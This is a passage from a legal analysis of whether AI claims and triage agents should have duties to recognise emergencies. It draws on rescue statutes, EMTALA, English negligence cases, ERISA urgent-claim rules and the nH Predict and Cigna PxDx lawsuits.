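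Running the agent from another country might not help the insurer. French law treats an offence committed through an electronic network against a resident of France as committed in France (Article 113-2-1, *Code pénal*, Legifrance, 2022). Defence lawyers could dispute whether ignoring a message is an offence committed "through" a network. The French article that punishes failure to assist also covers people who could safely prevent certain crimes and choose not to (Cour de cassation, 2013). This would matter if a user threatened somebody else.

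### Nearly free help, and a bad fit

All seven statutes excuse people from dangerous rescues, an excuse software never needs. The fifth customer in Essen met the legal duty by making a phone call, and the insurer's agent could do something comparable by adding two sentences to a reply it was already writing. If German law requires that much of a passer-by on a public holiday, it is hard to see why it should require less of an insurer that invited the message. This is the supporters' best argument, and it seems right for simple advice.

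These offences are hard to apply to AI agents because legislators wrote them for one person facing one emergency. The customers in Essen could have checked whether the man was breathing, but the claims agent has only a line of text about a man in another room and depends on the answers to any questions it asks. A court would also have to decide whether the agent's help was "necessary" when his wife was beside him and could have dialled the number herself.

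Rescue statutes fit AI agents even less well when the agents handle many messages. Suppose one in ten thousand of an insurer's million monthly messages describes a real emergency, and the agent recognises 95 percent of those. It will miss five people every month. Most people would condemn a man who stepped over five unconscious strangers a month, but an insurer with this record might be doing better than its old call centre did. The statutes don't account for this difference. If they require awareness, all five failures go unpunished, and if a legislature removed that requirement, each one could be a crime however good the system was.

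They also give companies a reason to stop reviewing flagged messages. An employee who reviews a message and knowingly ignores it can go to prison, but without a review nobody has the knowledge that the offence requires. The French ruling on the on-call doctor partly addresses this problem, but it probably applies only to people with a professional duty to assess the patient. The smaller penalties would not deter a company either. Vermont's maximum fine of $100 may embarrass a neighbour who failed to help, but a large insurer could easily afford to pay it for every missed message.

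This doesn't refute the principle that people should help when helping is easy, but it does suggest that extending section 323c or article 223-6 to "whoever operates an AI agent" would accomplish little. To work, a duty would have to cover how the company sets up and tests its agent, and liability couldn't depend on an employee having read the message.

### Asimov's First Law as a statute

In *Filling the AI Liability Gap*, the Pittsburgh trial lawyer Christopher M. Jacobs proposes a general duty along those lines. He starts from the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Jacobs would have legislatures require that AI systems be "designed, trained, and deployed in a manner reasonably calculated to prevent foreseeable harm". The duty would fall on the people and companies behind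 the system. A breach would be grounds for a negligence lawsuit, but companies would not be liable for every injury.

The proposal appeared on a law firm's blog, and Jacobs credits GPT-5 with research assistance, so it carries much less authority than a bill or a law reform commission's report. His main example is a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Jacobs concedes that American courts rarely require anyone to prevent self-harm unless there is a special relationship. He would add a duty of "ethical override", requiring the system to depart from a user's instructions when following them would foreseeably cause harm. For suicidal messages, he suggests referral to mental-health resources, escalation to human moderators, or ending the session. Ending the session seems a poor choice for someone in crisis, unless the company has already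 put them in touch with help.

Jacobs avoids the problem of awareness because his duty concerns design, so a company could breach it even if no one read the message. The drawback is that negligence suits require proof of causation, so a family in the Essen family's position would probably lose.

His wording also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether "prevent foreseeable harm" covers any harm the system could prevent or only harm it causes. Asimov's clause about inaction supports the first reading, but Jacobs describes the lawsuit as one for AI-induced injury, and the Belgian chatbot in his example allegedly encouraged the man. On the narrower reading, an insurer whose agent processes the appeal correctly but ignores the chest pain has not induced any injury, so it would owe the husband no more than it does now.

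## Emergency care mandates as a model for triage agents

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which Congress passed in 1986, requires American hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and asks for help, and to treat those who have an emergency. The duty depends on the hospital's role. People in danger go to an emergency department because they expect care there, and if it turns them away, they lose time they could have spent getting help elsewhere.

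The same reasoning could apply to a triage agent, since some patients now reach medical care through one. A 2026 review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, covers tools that assess patients at first contact, including in "virtual front-door" services. A duty based on this role would be narrower than a general duty to rescue and would fit the clinic much better than the insurer or the gas supplier.

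### What EMTALA requires

The screening duty applies to hospitals that have an emergency department and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Under the Social Security Administration's *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, the duty begins when a person "comes to the emergency department" and they, or someone acting for them, ask for an examination or treatment. The accompanying regulation, the eCFR's *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases*, defines this broadly. It includes people who ask for emergency help in the hospital's car park or driveway and, with some exceptions, patients in an ambulance that the hospital owns. No request is needed if a prudent layperson would believe from the person's appearance or behaviour that they need help.

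The hospital must then do a medical screening examination to determine whether the person has an emergency medical condition. The act defines this as acute symptoms so severe that, without immediate medical attention, they could reasonably be expected to put the person's health in serious jeopardy or seriously damage a bodily function or organ. A separate test applies to women in labour. Because the definition is based on symptoms, a man with severe chest pain may have an emergency condition even if tests later show his heart is fine.

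If the examination finds an emergency, the hospital must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. Stabilising means treating the patient until moving them is unlikely to make their condition materially worse. The hospital can transfer an unstable patient only if the patient requests it in writing or a physician certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. The receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient, and the first hospital must send the medical records.

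Under the regulation, a hospital may not delay care to ask about payment. Nor may it seek the insurer's authorisation, or tell the patient to seek it, until it has screened the patient and begun any treatment needed to stabilise them. If the couple in the chest-pain message went to an American emergency department, it would therefore have to examine the husband whatever the insurer had decided. Telling them so may be the most useful thing the claims agent could do, although it would not settle who pays the bill.

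A hospital that negligently breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $136,886 per violation, or $68,445 if it has fewer than 100 beds, according to the eCFR. A responsible physician can also be fined up to the higher amount. The health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) set these figures in January 2026. The White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* then cancelled the next increase. The government can also end the hospital's Medicare agreement, which is probably a much bigger threat for most hospitals.

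Anyone who suffers personal harm as a direct result of a violation can sue the hospital within two years for the damages that state law allows. Another medical facility that loses money because of the violation can also sue. The act allows lawsuits only against hospitals, so a patient could not use it to sue the developer of the hospital's AI agent.

### Does a message count as coming to the hospital?

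EMTALA generally does not cover people who contact a hospital remotely. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells its inspectors that the regulation does not apply to someone who is neither on hospital property nor in one of the hospital's own ambulances. During the pandemic, CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions for Hospitals and Critical Access Hospitals regarding EMTALA* (2020) confirmed that evaluating people remotely creates no EMTALA obligation if they have not physically come to the hospital. The table shows how these rules apply to the baby who has a fever and will not wake properly.

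| Where the baby is | How the parent seeks help | Does EMTALA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| At home | Message to the agent of a clinic with no emergency department | No |
| At home | Message to a hospital's agent | No |
| In another company's ambulance | The crew phones the hospital | Not until the ambulance reaches hospital property |
| In the hospital car park | Message to the hospital's agent | Probably |
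| In the emergency department | Check-in screen run by an agent | Yes |

The same message to the same software can therefore trigger a federal duty or not, depending on where the parent is standing. This seems arbitrary for a duty to recognise an emergency, since the agent has the same information whether the baby is in the car park or at home. But it makes sense for the act's other duties, because hospital staff can run out to a car park but can't stabilise a baby five miles away. If EMTALA were extended to messages, it would therefore have to require less than full screening and treatment.

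EMTALA does not apply to a hospital's off-campus departments that do not qualify as emergency departments, but CMS still requires them to have procedures for patients who need immediate care. Those procedures may simply direct staff to call 911. A similar requirement would suit a triage agent. The clinic would have to decide in advance what happens when the agent recognises an emergency, and make sure that it happens.

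Legislators could also borrow EMTALA's test for which services the duty covers. A hospital department can qualify as an emergency department if the hospital presents it to the public, through its name, signs or advertising, as a place that treats emergencies without an appointment. An agent that a clinic advertises as the place to report urgent symptoms would meet a similar test, but an insurer's claims agent would not. States could act without waiting for Congress, because EMTALA overrides state law only where the two directly conflict.

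### Can software do the screening?

Under the current rules, an AI agent almost certainly can't perform the required screening examination. The regulation, as it stood in July 2026, requires "individual(s)" whom the hospital's bylaws or rules designate as qualified to do it. In its 2020 answers, CMS gave physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and specially trained registered nurses as examples, all working within the limits of state licensing law, and software has no licence. A hospital couldn't solve the problem by naming its agent in the bylaws, because the government need not accept a hospital's view of who is qualified, as *Excerpts from Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) manual* explains. The 2020 answers allow screening by video when a qualified human conducts it.

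An agent could probably still do triage, which CMS distinguishes from screening. Triage sets the order in which clinicians see patients, while screening continues until a clinician can say with reasonable confidence whether there is an emergency. A hospital could therefore let an agent rank patients, as long as it did not treat the agent's rating as the screening examination.

The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. Suppose the check-in screen tells a parent that the baby's symptoms look mild and that a pharmacist could help, and the family goes home before a nurse sees them. CMS warns that a hospital may have "dumped" a patient who leaves at its suggestion after screening has revealed an emergency. The agency would probably be no more lenient when nobody had examined the baby. Hospitals also can't postpone their duty by leaving ambulance patients on stretchers, so they presumably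 couldn't postpone it by keeping the parent answering questions on a screen.

### Uniform screening and repeated mistakes

EMTALA does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In CMS's view, a hospital meets the screening requirement if it applies, without discrimination, a process "reasonably calculated" to determine whether there is an emergency. A misdiagnosis is not a violation if the hospital used all its resources. Federal courts have often taken a similar approach, asking whether the patient got the same screening as others with the same symptoms and leaving mistaken diagnoses to state malpractice law. Most reported EMTALA lawsuits about waiting-room patients depend on the screening requirement, according to *Medical Malpractice in the Waiting Room*.

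Suppose nurses rely on an agent to screen patients, and it rates every drowsy baby with a fever as routine. A court that looked only at uniformity would find no violation, because the hospital treated all these babies alike. The words "reasonably calculated" offer a better argument for a violation. A hospital that never tested its agent on feverish babies would struggle to show that its process was designed to find the ones in danger. But a hospital that tested the agent thoroughly and still missed a baby in danger would probably have complied.

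That result is defensible for a law against turning patients away, but it makes EMTALA a weak safeguard against one of the main risks of using software, which is that the same mistake can affect thousands of patients. The size of this risk is unclear because the effect of AI triage in real emergency departments is still "inadequately characterized", according to *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*.

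The ban on unequal screening, however, would be easier to enforce against software than against nurses. An inspector could submit the same symptoms a hundred times, changing only the patient's name, insurance or command of English, and compare the ratings. An agent would fail this test if it rated the baby as urgent when the parent wrote fluent English but as routine when the parent wrote broken English, even if its ratings were accurate on average.

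### A receptionist in Croydon

English courts have imposed duties on emergency services through the ordinary law of negligence. In May 2010 an attacker struck Michael Darnley on the head. A friend drove him to a hospital in Croydon, where he told the receptionist that he felt very unwell and thought he had a head injury. She told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes to take paracetamol at home, collapsed there about 45 minutes later, and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have made a nearly full recovery if he had collapsed at the hospital.

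Darnley lost at trial and in the Court of Appeal but won in the UK Supreme Court (*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, 2018). Lord Lloyd-Jones held that the hospital owed him a duty of care once staff had booked him in, and that this included taking reasonable care not to give him misleading information. The duty existed even though the receptionist had no medical training. Her role affected only the standard she had to meet, which was that of an averagely competent and well-informed emergency receptionist.

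A clinic could hardly avoid this duty by giving the receptionist's job to software. Suppose its agent tells the parent that someone will read the message within four hours, when a nurse reviews messages about drowsy babies within ten minutes. If the parent gives up and puts the baby to bed, the case looks much like Darnley's. The required standard would probably depend on the agent's job. Software that only books appointments would have to describe the clinic's system accurately, while software that the clinic presents as a triage service might have to meet a standard closer to a triage nurse's.

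The decision is less helpful to patients whose emergency goes unnoticed. Darnley also complained that the reception staff failed to assess him for priority triage, but the trial judge rejected this because his condition had not appeared serious enough to need a nurse immediately. He won because the receptionist misinformed him about the waiting time. An agent that gives accurate waiting times but overlooks a serious symptom would not breach the duty to avoid misinforming patients, although the clinic might be liable for careless triage.

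Two of the appeal judges had worried that hospitals would respond to such a duty by telling receptionists to say as little as possible. Lord Lloyd-Jones thought this fear considerably overstated. The fear is more realistic for AI agents, because a company can silence all of them with one line of instructions, whereas receptionists will probably keep answering worried patients whatever the policy. The court suggested that hospitals could give patients the correct information in a leaflet or a prominent notice. A company could also avoid liability this way, since its agent could easily show the same notice to everyone.

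### An ambulance that came late

In February 1991 a doctor visited a woman in London who was having an asthma attack, and called an ambulance at 4.25 pm. The control room replied "okay doctor". When the woman's husband rang 13 minutes later, the control room told him to allow another seven or eight minutes, and when the doctor rang again it promised the ambulance in a couple of minutes. The ambulance took 34 minutes to travel six and a half miles and arrived at 5.05, and a crew member falsified the arrival time. The woman had stopped breathing before it arrived, which a prompt ambulance would very probably have prevented.

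The ambulance service argued that it was like a volunteer rescuer, whose only duty is not to make things worse. Lord Woolf rejected this in the Court of Appeal's *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), holding that the service owed the woman a duty of care once it accepted the call. He compared ambulance crews with doctors and nurses, and distinguished them from the police and fire services, whose main duty is to the public at large. The family's reliance on the answers also mattered. The doctor testified that if she had known the ambulance would take 40 minutes, she would probably have asked the husband to drive.

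An agent can easily accept a call for help. If a clinic's agent tells a parent that a nurse is about to ring, the parent may wait by the phone instead of calling an ambulance. The clinic might say that the reply was automatic and that no employee had agreed to anything. Lord Woolf dealt with a slightly similar point when he noted that the ambulance service apparently attended every call automatically, and held that this did not prevent acceptance. He was describing a policy that humans carried out, but a parent would rely on a reply from software in the same way.

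A later case suggests that the rule can extend beyond health services. A mother told a police call handler that her daughter needed hospital treatment, and the handler replied "leave that with us". According to Weightmans' *Emergency services owe duty of care to individual following 999 call*, the judge found that without this assurance the mother would have called an ambulance herself or asked a relative to help. The police also lost on appeal, even though the danger to the daughter came from herself. Deka Chambers' *Assumption of responsibility* (2019) calls the appeal judge's reasoning "not altogether persuasive" and doubts that the case was like Kent's.

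If the decision is right, companies should be careful with their agents' polite phrases. A customer service agent might normally write "I've passed this on and someone will take care of it" about a missing parcel, but the same reply to a customer who reports a smell of gas could give the supplier a duty it would not otherwise have had.

### South Africa's right to emergency treatment

Section 27(3) of South Africa's constitution states that no one may be refused emergency medical treatment. The country's Constitutional Court interpreted this clause in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997), after a man with chronic kidney failure sought dialysis from a state hospital that had too few machines. The court ruled against him, holding that the clause covers sudden catastrophes, not ongoing treatment of chronic illness, and that it entitles people to treatment that is necessary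 and available. The court thought one purpose of the clause was to stop bureaucratic formalities from obstructing emergency treatment.

This right doesn't depend on whether the patient has reached hospital property, so it could in principle apply to a message. Requiring the parent to register and enter a policy number before the agent connects them to an ambulance service looks like the kind of formality the court had in mind. It is less clear that an agent "refuses" treatment when it misreads a message, particularly if the clinic using it offers no emergency treatment. The ruling on dialysis also suggests that a right like this would do little to make clinics hire more nurses for urgent cases.

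### Who pays for the mandate

The American Association for Physician Leadership describes EMTALA as an unfunded mandate on emergency departments and on-call specialists. Hospitals have to examine and stabilise patients who cannot pay, then absorb the cost or recover it from other patients and taxpayers. A hospital can escape the screening duty by closing its emergency department, which would leave the people nearby worse off.

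A mandate for triage agents could shift costs in a similar way. The cheapest way for a clinic to comply would be to send anyone with a worrying symptom to an emergency department. Suppose a clinic's agent receives 10,000 messages a month, and the clinic responds to the new law by raising its emergency referrals from 2 percent of patients to 10 percent. Its nurses would have somewhat less work, but hospitals would have to examine up to 800 extra patients a month.

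This is a good reason not to define the duty as referring every possible emergency. It is a weaker objection to requiring the clinic to have a nurse available for urgent cases, because the clinic would pay for the nurse itself. EMTALA's transfer rules also support this requirement, since a hospital can't send an unstable patient elsewhere without first arranging care there. The law could likewise require a clinic to confirm that someone has accepted the baby's case before considering the case handed off.

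The English decisions also make some allowance for scarce resources. Lord Woolf stressed that an ambulance had been available and that nobody else needed it, and he doubted that courts were suited to deciding how many ambulances a service should have. By the same reasoning, a court might excuse a clinic whose only nurse was busy with another emergency. It might also be reluctant to say that the clinic should have employed two, so legislators or a regulator would probably have to set any minimum level of staffing behind a triage agent.

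## Insurance claims: urgent-claim rules and lawsuits over automated denials

American law already requires many health plans to recognise urgent requests. This duty is limited to requests for cover, so it is narrower than a duty to rescue. But unlike the common law and EMTALA, it applies fairly directly to the chest-pain message.

### The urgent-claim rule

A federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs the health plans that many Americans get through private employers. The eCFR's *Claims procedure* contains the Labor Department's regulation on how these plans must handle claims. The department wrote the regulation after the president directed it to make plans decide urgent cases within 72 hours, according to the Federal Register's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (2000).

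A claim is urgent if applying the ordinary deadlines could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function, or if a physician who knows the patient's condition believes the patient would suffer severe pain that can't be adequately managed without the treatment. If such a physician determines that a claim is urgent, the plan must accept it. Otherwise someone at the plan must judge the danger as "a prudent layperson who possesses an average knowledge of health and medicine" would.

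Like EMTALA's definition of an emergency, this prudent layperson standard depends on the symptoms, not the later diagnosis, so chest pain since the morning would almost certainly qualify. The woman does not have to call her message urgent, because the definition covers any claim that meets the test.

| Type of request | Ordinary deadline | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before treatment | 15 days, with one possible extension of 15 days | 72 hours |
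| More of a treatment already under way | As for a new request | 24 hours, if the patient asks at least 24 hours before it runs out |
| Appeal against a refusal before treatment | 30 days, or 15 days for each of two appeals | 72 hours |
| Request that does not follow the plan's filing procedure | 5 days to explain the procedure | 24 hours to explain the procedure |

These limits are maximums, and the plan must decide urgent claims "as soon as possible, taking into account the medical exigencies". A decision can still take longer than 72 hours if a new claim lacks necessary information. The plan then has 24 hours to ask for it, the patient gets at least 48 hours to reply, and the plan has up to 48 more hours to decide, which adds up to five days.

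Under the regulation, "an individual acting on behalf of the plan" must use a layperson's judgement to decide whether a claim is urgent. In ordinary legal usage an individual is a human being, so an insurer that lets an AI agent alone make this decision may be breaking the rule. The insurer could reply that its managers made the judgement in advance when they configured the agent. This reply is weak because the test concerns the danger to a particular patient, and the managers knew nothing about that patient when they configured the agent.

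### Seventy-two hours is a long time for chest pain

How the rule applies to the woman's message depends on what the insurer refused. If it refused her husband's hospital visit, the message is an urgent appeal, and the insurer has at most 72 hours to decide it. She may appeal orally or in writing, so a chat message should count. If the refusal was based on a medical judgement, whoever decides the appeal must consult a health professional who had no part in the original decision.

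If the refusal had instead concerned something unrelated, such as her own physiotherapy, her remark about her husband would be a new request made in the wrong place. The insurer would have 24 hours to tell her how to file it properly, if her message reached a person or unit that normally handles benefits and named the patient, the symptom and the treatment. Her message comes close to meeting these conditions. The rule requires only modest attention to something a customer mentions in passing, and it seems well suited to a claims agent.

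Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies sell under contract with Medicare, follow separate regulations. They too must decide within 72 hours if waiting could seriously jeopardise the patient's life or health. A plan must speed up its decision when a physician says this is necessary, but when only the patient asks, the plan judges the urgency itself. Because the process starts with a request for a faster decision, a patient who mentions chest pain without making that request is less protected than under the employer-plan rule.

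All of these deadlines are for decisions about cover. They don't require the insurer to call an ambulance or to tell the woman to call one, so an insurer could approve the hospital visit promptly and correctly while the husband died at home.

The couple probably do not need the approval they are waiting for. Under the No Surprises Act, a federal law that also uses the prudent layperson standard, employer plans and insurers that cover emergency care cannot require prior authorisation for it. The claims regulation also bars a plan from refusing a claim for lack of prior approval if seeking approval could have seriously endangered the patient. The agent could tell the couple this in one sentence, but the deadline rules do not require it to. Requiring it would be a small change, because the plan must already do the harder work of identifying urgent claims.

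### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the three best-known lawsuits over automated claims handling, the plaintiffs complain that insurers used software to refuse care or payment. None of the cases concerns an ignored emergency, but they show whom patients can sue, and for what, after software has handled a claim.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns post-acute care, which patients receive while recovering from a serious illness or injury. The plaintiffs are Medicare Advantage patients and the estates of patients who have died. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians. They say the program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients, and that employees had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs. They also say that patients whose coverage ended too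 early got worse, and that some died.

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge John Tunheim ruled on that request in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what nH Predict did. Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that they could never finish the process. They said UnitedHealth paid the few claims that reached the late stages and issued a new denial whenever a patient won.

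Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law preempts, or overrides, the state law they rely on. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without reconsidering what Medicare covers.

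According to DLA Piper (2025), the court treated the complaint that the insurer used AI contrary to its contract separately from the denial of benefits. This gives patients a basis for suing, but an insurer could remove it by changing its documents to say that software helps decide claims. A patient could then receive exactly the same treatment and have no broken promise to sue over.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents including its claims policies, employees' performance reviews and material on its internal AI review board, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Some of the records go back to January 2017, before nH Predict went into use in July 2019. The court wanted them as a baseline because a Senate subcommittee had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for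 post-acute care more than doubled after the company adopted the software. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, says that the program supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

In September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The amendment concerned the filed-rate defence, which generally blocks lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In its amended answer, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet formally cover anyone beyond the named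 plaintiffs.

### Humana and the same program

*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, also concerns nH Predict and Medicare Advantage. Humana got the program from its contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of its competitor UnitedHealth. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana refused the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal, and five more times after a later hospital stay.

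The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) let four claims proceed: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. (One sentence of the ruling describes the unjust enrichment claim as preempted, but the reasoning and the final order let it proceed.) The judge read these claims as complaints that the patients had paid for individual assessment by medical professionals but received an assessment by software.

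Under this theory, a patient could win without proving that any refusal was wrong. But the damages would reflect the overpaid part of the premium, which is a very small remedy for someone whose health collapsed after losing care.

The fraud claim may be vulnerable. It concerns what Humana failed to disclose when it sold its plans, and in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit over how UnitedHealthcare marketed its Medicare Advantage plans. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the lower court dismissed the suit solely because of federal preemption. The Ninth Circuit covers western states, so its decisions do not bind a judge in Kentucky, but Humana will presumably cite this one.

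The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask the court to certify a class. The two sides' written arguments on that request run until April 2027, so any trial is a long way off.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The earliest of the three lawsuits, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023 and concerns Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system. The plaintiffs, members of health plans that Cigna administered, allege that PxDx flagged treatments that did not match preset criteria and that Cigna's doctors then rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

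In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, or two others, and that they could not sue over it. Kisting-Leung had complained about Cigna's refusal to pay for an ultrasound. A Cigna medical officer had stated that patients always receive a particular letter after a PxDx denial, and that no such letter existed for these three people. The judge accepted this because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

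The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the refused benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The remaining plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in plan members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied any breach and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

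By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for class certification by 29 October. Trial was scheduled to start on 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

### How good are the figures?

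Several striking numbers from these cases circulate as though the rulings had confirmed them, which they did not.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of denials reversed on appeal | Complaints against UnitedHealth and Humana | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |
| Over 80% of refused prior authorisations reversed | Complaint against UnitedHealth | Allegation; UnitedHealth denies it |
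| About 0.2% of policyholders appeal | Complaint against Humana | Allegation |
| 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each | ProPublica's reporting, repeated in the complaint against Cigna | Allegation in court; Cigna disputes the report |
| Denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled | Senate subcommittee's 2024 report on Medicare Advantage insurers | Finding of a congressional investigation |

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the reversal rates and adds that some of the data appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, the 90 percent figure is weak evidence about nH Predict. The figure's appearance in two complaints doesn't make it more reliable, because the same two law firms represent the plaintiffs in both cases and in the Cigna case.

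Even an accurate reversal rate would not measure how often the software is wrong. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports the Humana plaintiffs' allegation that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If that figure and the 90 percent reversal rate were right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were mistaken. Perhaps only patients with the clearest cases appeal, or perhaps many others have good cases but are too ill to pursue them.

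The 1.2-second figure is somewhat better sourced. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, took it from documents. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. If the alleged numbers are right, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 refusals. A review that short may be tolerable when a billing code plainly doesn't match a diagnosis, but it is too short to assess anyone medically.

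### Many hands on one claim

At least five parties could share responsibility if an insurer's software mishandled the husband's request, and each could offer a defence. The software vendor can say that it supplied an estimate and left the decision to the insurer, and the insurer can say that its physicians decide. The reviewing physician can point to the length of the queue and the software's recommendation. The employer that sponsors the plan may never have seen the message, although the claims regulation imposes its deadlines on the "plan administrator", a role the employer often holds. The husband's own doctor, if he has one, can say that the insurer refused to pay.

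When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He preferred to judge each person by their own contribution, including what they knew and what they could have done differently. He was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and with blaming the whole organisation, which can excuse every individual.

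That approach works reasonably well for the people who set up a claims system. A manager who launched the agent after seeing test results that showed it missed chest pain made a large and identifiable contribution. The approach works less well if nobody ran the test, because each person can say that testing was someone else's job. One response is to name a responsible person for each agent in advance.

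A named person could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers instead. A doctor who approves refusals in batches fits this description well, because the doctor is putting their name to decisions that the software and the company's targets largely determine.

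In these three lawsuits, however, the patients sued companies and named no reviewing doctor as a defendant. The vendor naviHealth is a defendant in the UnitedHealth case. In the Humana case, which involves the same program, the plaintiffs have only subpoenaed naviHealth's documents, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). Humana has subpoenaed three former naviHealth employees.

*Wickline v. State of California*, which a California appeal court decided in 1986, is the classic case on how payers and doctors share responsibility. Lois Wickline had surgery on a blocked artery in 1977 under Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes. After complications, her surgeon asked Medi-Cal to pay for eight more days in hospital, but its medical consultant approved four. Her doctors did not ask again and sent her home. Her leg deteriorated there, and surgeons later had to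 amputate it.

She sued the state and won at trial, but lost on appeal. The court reasoned that her doctors had decided to discharge her, and that a doctor who goes along with a payer's limits without protest remains responsible for the patient. It added that payers can be liable when defects in the design or implementation of their cost controls lead to medically inappropriate decisions, for example if they arbitrarily ignore a doctor's appeal on a patient's behalf.

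That remark was not necessary to the outcome, so later courts did not have to follow it, but it describes a badly designed claims agent well. An agent that processes an appeal but discards the sentence about chest pain has a defect in design or implementation. The part of the decision that spared the state liability also helps the couple. Wickline's doctors could have protested and kept her in hospital, but the husband has not seen a doctor, so the insurer can't shift responsibility to one.

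### Claims that federal law removes

*Wickline* involved a state programme, but for the two groups covered by the urgent-claim rules above, federal law blocks much of the legal remedy an injured patient might otherwise seek.

The main obstacle for patients in employer plans is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila's plan would not pay for the painkiller his doctor prescribed unless he first tried a cheaper one. He took the cheaper drug and was hospitalized with a severe reaction. He sued under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in their treatment decisions, but the court held that ERISA displaced his claim. Patients like Davila can use ERISA's own remedies, chiefly an order to pay the benefit due, but generally cannot recover damages for their injuries.

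If a plan breaks the claims regulation, the patient may sue without finishing the plan's appeals. But in the case of the chest-pain message, the benefit at stake is the cost of a hospital visit. If the husband died at home, there was no visit to pay for, and the plan may owe his widow nothing.

Federal Medicare law can also preempt state-law claims by Medicare Advantage patients. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky cites a 2018 Montana decision, *Alston v. United Healthcare Services*, about a man who said that a late coverage decision had made his condition worse. His claims for negligence, emotional distress and breach of contract were all preempted. The Minnesota judge likewise dismissed claims under state laws that require insurers to evaluate claims promptly and individually, because Medicare's regulations already cover how and when insurers must do so.

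The law has the most detailed rules on urgency for the plans where a patient injured by delay is least likely to be compensated. Regulators can still act, and Medicare can penalise a plan that breaks its rules. But insurers running these plans face little threat of a large damages award, which might otherwise persuade them to test their agents on messages about chest pain.

### Dividing liability by control

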